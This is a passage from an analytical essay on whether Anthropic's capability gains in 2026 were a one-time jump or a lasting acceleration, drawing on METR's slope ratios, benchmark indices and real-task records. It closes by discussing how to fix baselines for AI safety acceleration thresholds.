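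The case against a pure jump thus depends on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. They are also the last points on the line, where an error changes the slope most. For instance, if an analyst dated the newest models by the end of training and the older ones by their release two months after training, the inconsistency would add almost 5 points to the apparent gain, at 29 points a year.

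Scores from unreleased models would be even more useful in a slowdown. A company is more likely to hold back a disappointing model than a good one, so the slowdown might not appear in public scores for months. To detect it sooner, an evaluator would need scores for every large training run, including those that set no record.

Few people now defend a jump with no change of slope, and the remaining dispute is about how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope. Anthropic gained 29 points a year instead of 15, or about 14 extra points in the year to October 2026. If 5.8 of them were a one-time jump, the other 8 correspond to a slope ratio of about 1.5. dprkay's preferred version has a jump and a ratio of 1.63, or 1.69 if the faster growth starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. The delay makes sense because researchers need time to learn to use a new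 model, and training its successors takes even longer.

The choice matters more for the forecast than for the description of 2026. All three versions below start from the same level in October 2026.

| Reading of the past year | Growth from now on | Rise by October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope only | 29 points a year | 58 points |
| Jump plus a slope ratio of 1.63 | 25 points a year | 50 points |
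| Jump only | 15 points a year | 31 points |

The first two forecasts are closer to each other than to the third, so a forecaster can accept that Mythos was partly a jump and still expect fast growth.

Looking at one family of models doesn't resolve the question either. dprkay finds that recent models outside the Mythos family improve by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. These rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. The smaller models may be catching up by training on Mythos's outputs, and if so, their growth will slow once they get close. That would look like rate reversion on a chart of the smaller models, even if Anthropic's best models were improving as fast as before.

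### One company or the whole field?

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

 

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offered a third explanation after METR's report, that Anthropic's break is the 2024 reasoning speed-up arriving late. On this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's growth didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had done a year earlier. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not growing four times as fast as it used to.

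nostalgebraist sees Anthropic's late-2025 break in the public ECI too, without any unreleased models, though the data are sparse and noisy. Anthropic had been growing a little faster than OpenAI before either company's break, and it is growing a little faster again now that both have had one, which is how it caught up.

The public frontier shows no second break. The ECI record rose by 15.6 points a year from November 2025 to September 2026, almost exactly its rate after the 2024 break. METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months in January 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues found the same rate when they tested public models in November. This doesn't contradict METR's assessment, since Anthropic started from behind and its newest models were still unreleased. But if Anthropic now leads and keeps its pace, the ECI record has to rise faster too. By the earlier formula for permanent shocks,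 an increase from 15 to 29 points a year should show up after about four months.

The late-arrival account also predicts that Anthropic's growth will now stay roughly constant, whereas growth driven by ever better AI researchers should keep speeding up. dprkay suspects the ratio was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently. That would favour the AI-researcher account, but there are too few models to be sure.

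### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That rules out one of Todd's explanations for a lasting change of slope, though dprkay notes that it may not rule out a single unusually large training run. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they do not settle how much came from AI.

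METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% is taken literally, AI accounts for 0.72 of the rise from 1 to 1.9, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times its old rate. AI then makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is well above Todd's 1.2 from the spring but below the factor of 2 in Anthropic's August report, which compared research with AI to research without it. The slope ratio instead compares the present with the past, so the two measures can fall on different sides of a threshold even if both are accurate.

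Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They would also be useless for detecting a slowdown, because they compare working with AI to working without it. If each further improvement in the models became harder to find, both reported productivity and counts of merged code could reach record highs while progress slowed.

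METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would halt progress within the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Evidence from real work

The AECI consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, which METR lists among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. Naam argues the same point using OpenAI's records of how often its AI completed tasks for its own researchers. OpenAI first published monthly figures for January to July 2026, then in November published a longer series that used a revised method. Google's similar chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth.

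Naam's comparison is a strong argument against reading benchmark horizons as the length of real jobs that AI can do. If the 33-fold gap at OpenAI stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace. The evidence that the gap is growing covers only June to October. METR's trend predicts slightly more than one doubling in those four months, so the claim that the gap is growing rests on the absence of about one doubling.

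Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve. Suppose that AI used to complete 60% of two-hour tasks and would now complete 80% of the same kind. If a third of the new requests are tasks that nobody would previously have given to an AI, and it completes 40% of those, the recorded success rate is only 67%, which hides most of the improvement. A real slowdown would produce the same flat record, so nobody could tell the two apart from success rates alone. OpenAI could distinguish them by running an older model on a sample of current requests.

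None of this refutes METR's slope ratio. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data, because Anthropic has released little comparably detailed data, and the slope ratio doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. But the evidence weakens the inference from "AECI grows twice as fast" to "AI becomes useful twice as fast". METR notes that the error could also run in the other direction, because AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

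### Baselines for thresholds

A threshold for acceleration needs a baseline rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, proposes that an evaluator measure AI progress, determine a baseline trend and then check whether a model breaks it. The baseline period should be fixed, because a gradual acceleration may never show up against a moving baseline.

METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025. If an evaluator in 2028 instead used the two years after October 2025, the accelerated pace measured in 2026 would become the baseline, so growth of 29 points a year would give a ratio of 1.

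If growth was unusual during the baseline period, a fixed baseline distorts every later comparison. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would inflate every later ratio. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers suggests how large this effect could be. An evaluator could report one ratio against the company's own past growth and another against the field's, and fix both baselines before seeing the results.

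Even with a good baseline, a single jump can be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. Under the rule discussed earlier, a model crosses the threshold if progress is at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. At Anthropic's old rate of 13.6 points a year, that is a gain of 17 points in three months instead of 3.4. If the evaluator compared only the first and last scores, one jump a little over twice the size of Mythos's lead would meet this threshold. Requiring several new models within the period, each further ahead of the trend than the last, would prevent this error.

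A slowdown would not trigger these thresholds, which are designed to catch accelerations, but it could distort a moving baseline. If growth halved for a year and then recovered, comparing the recovery year with the slow year would give a ratio of 2 and trigger a false alarm. Against a fixed baseline, the ratio would be 0.5 in the slow year and 1 after the recovery.
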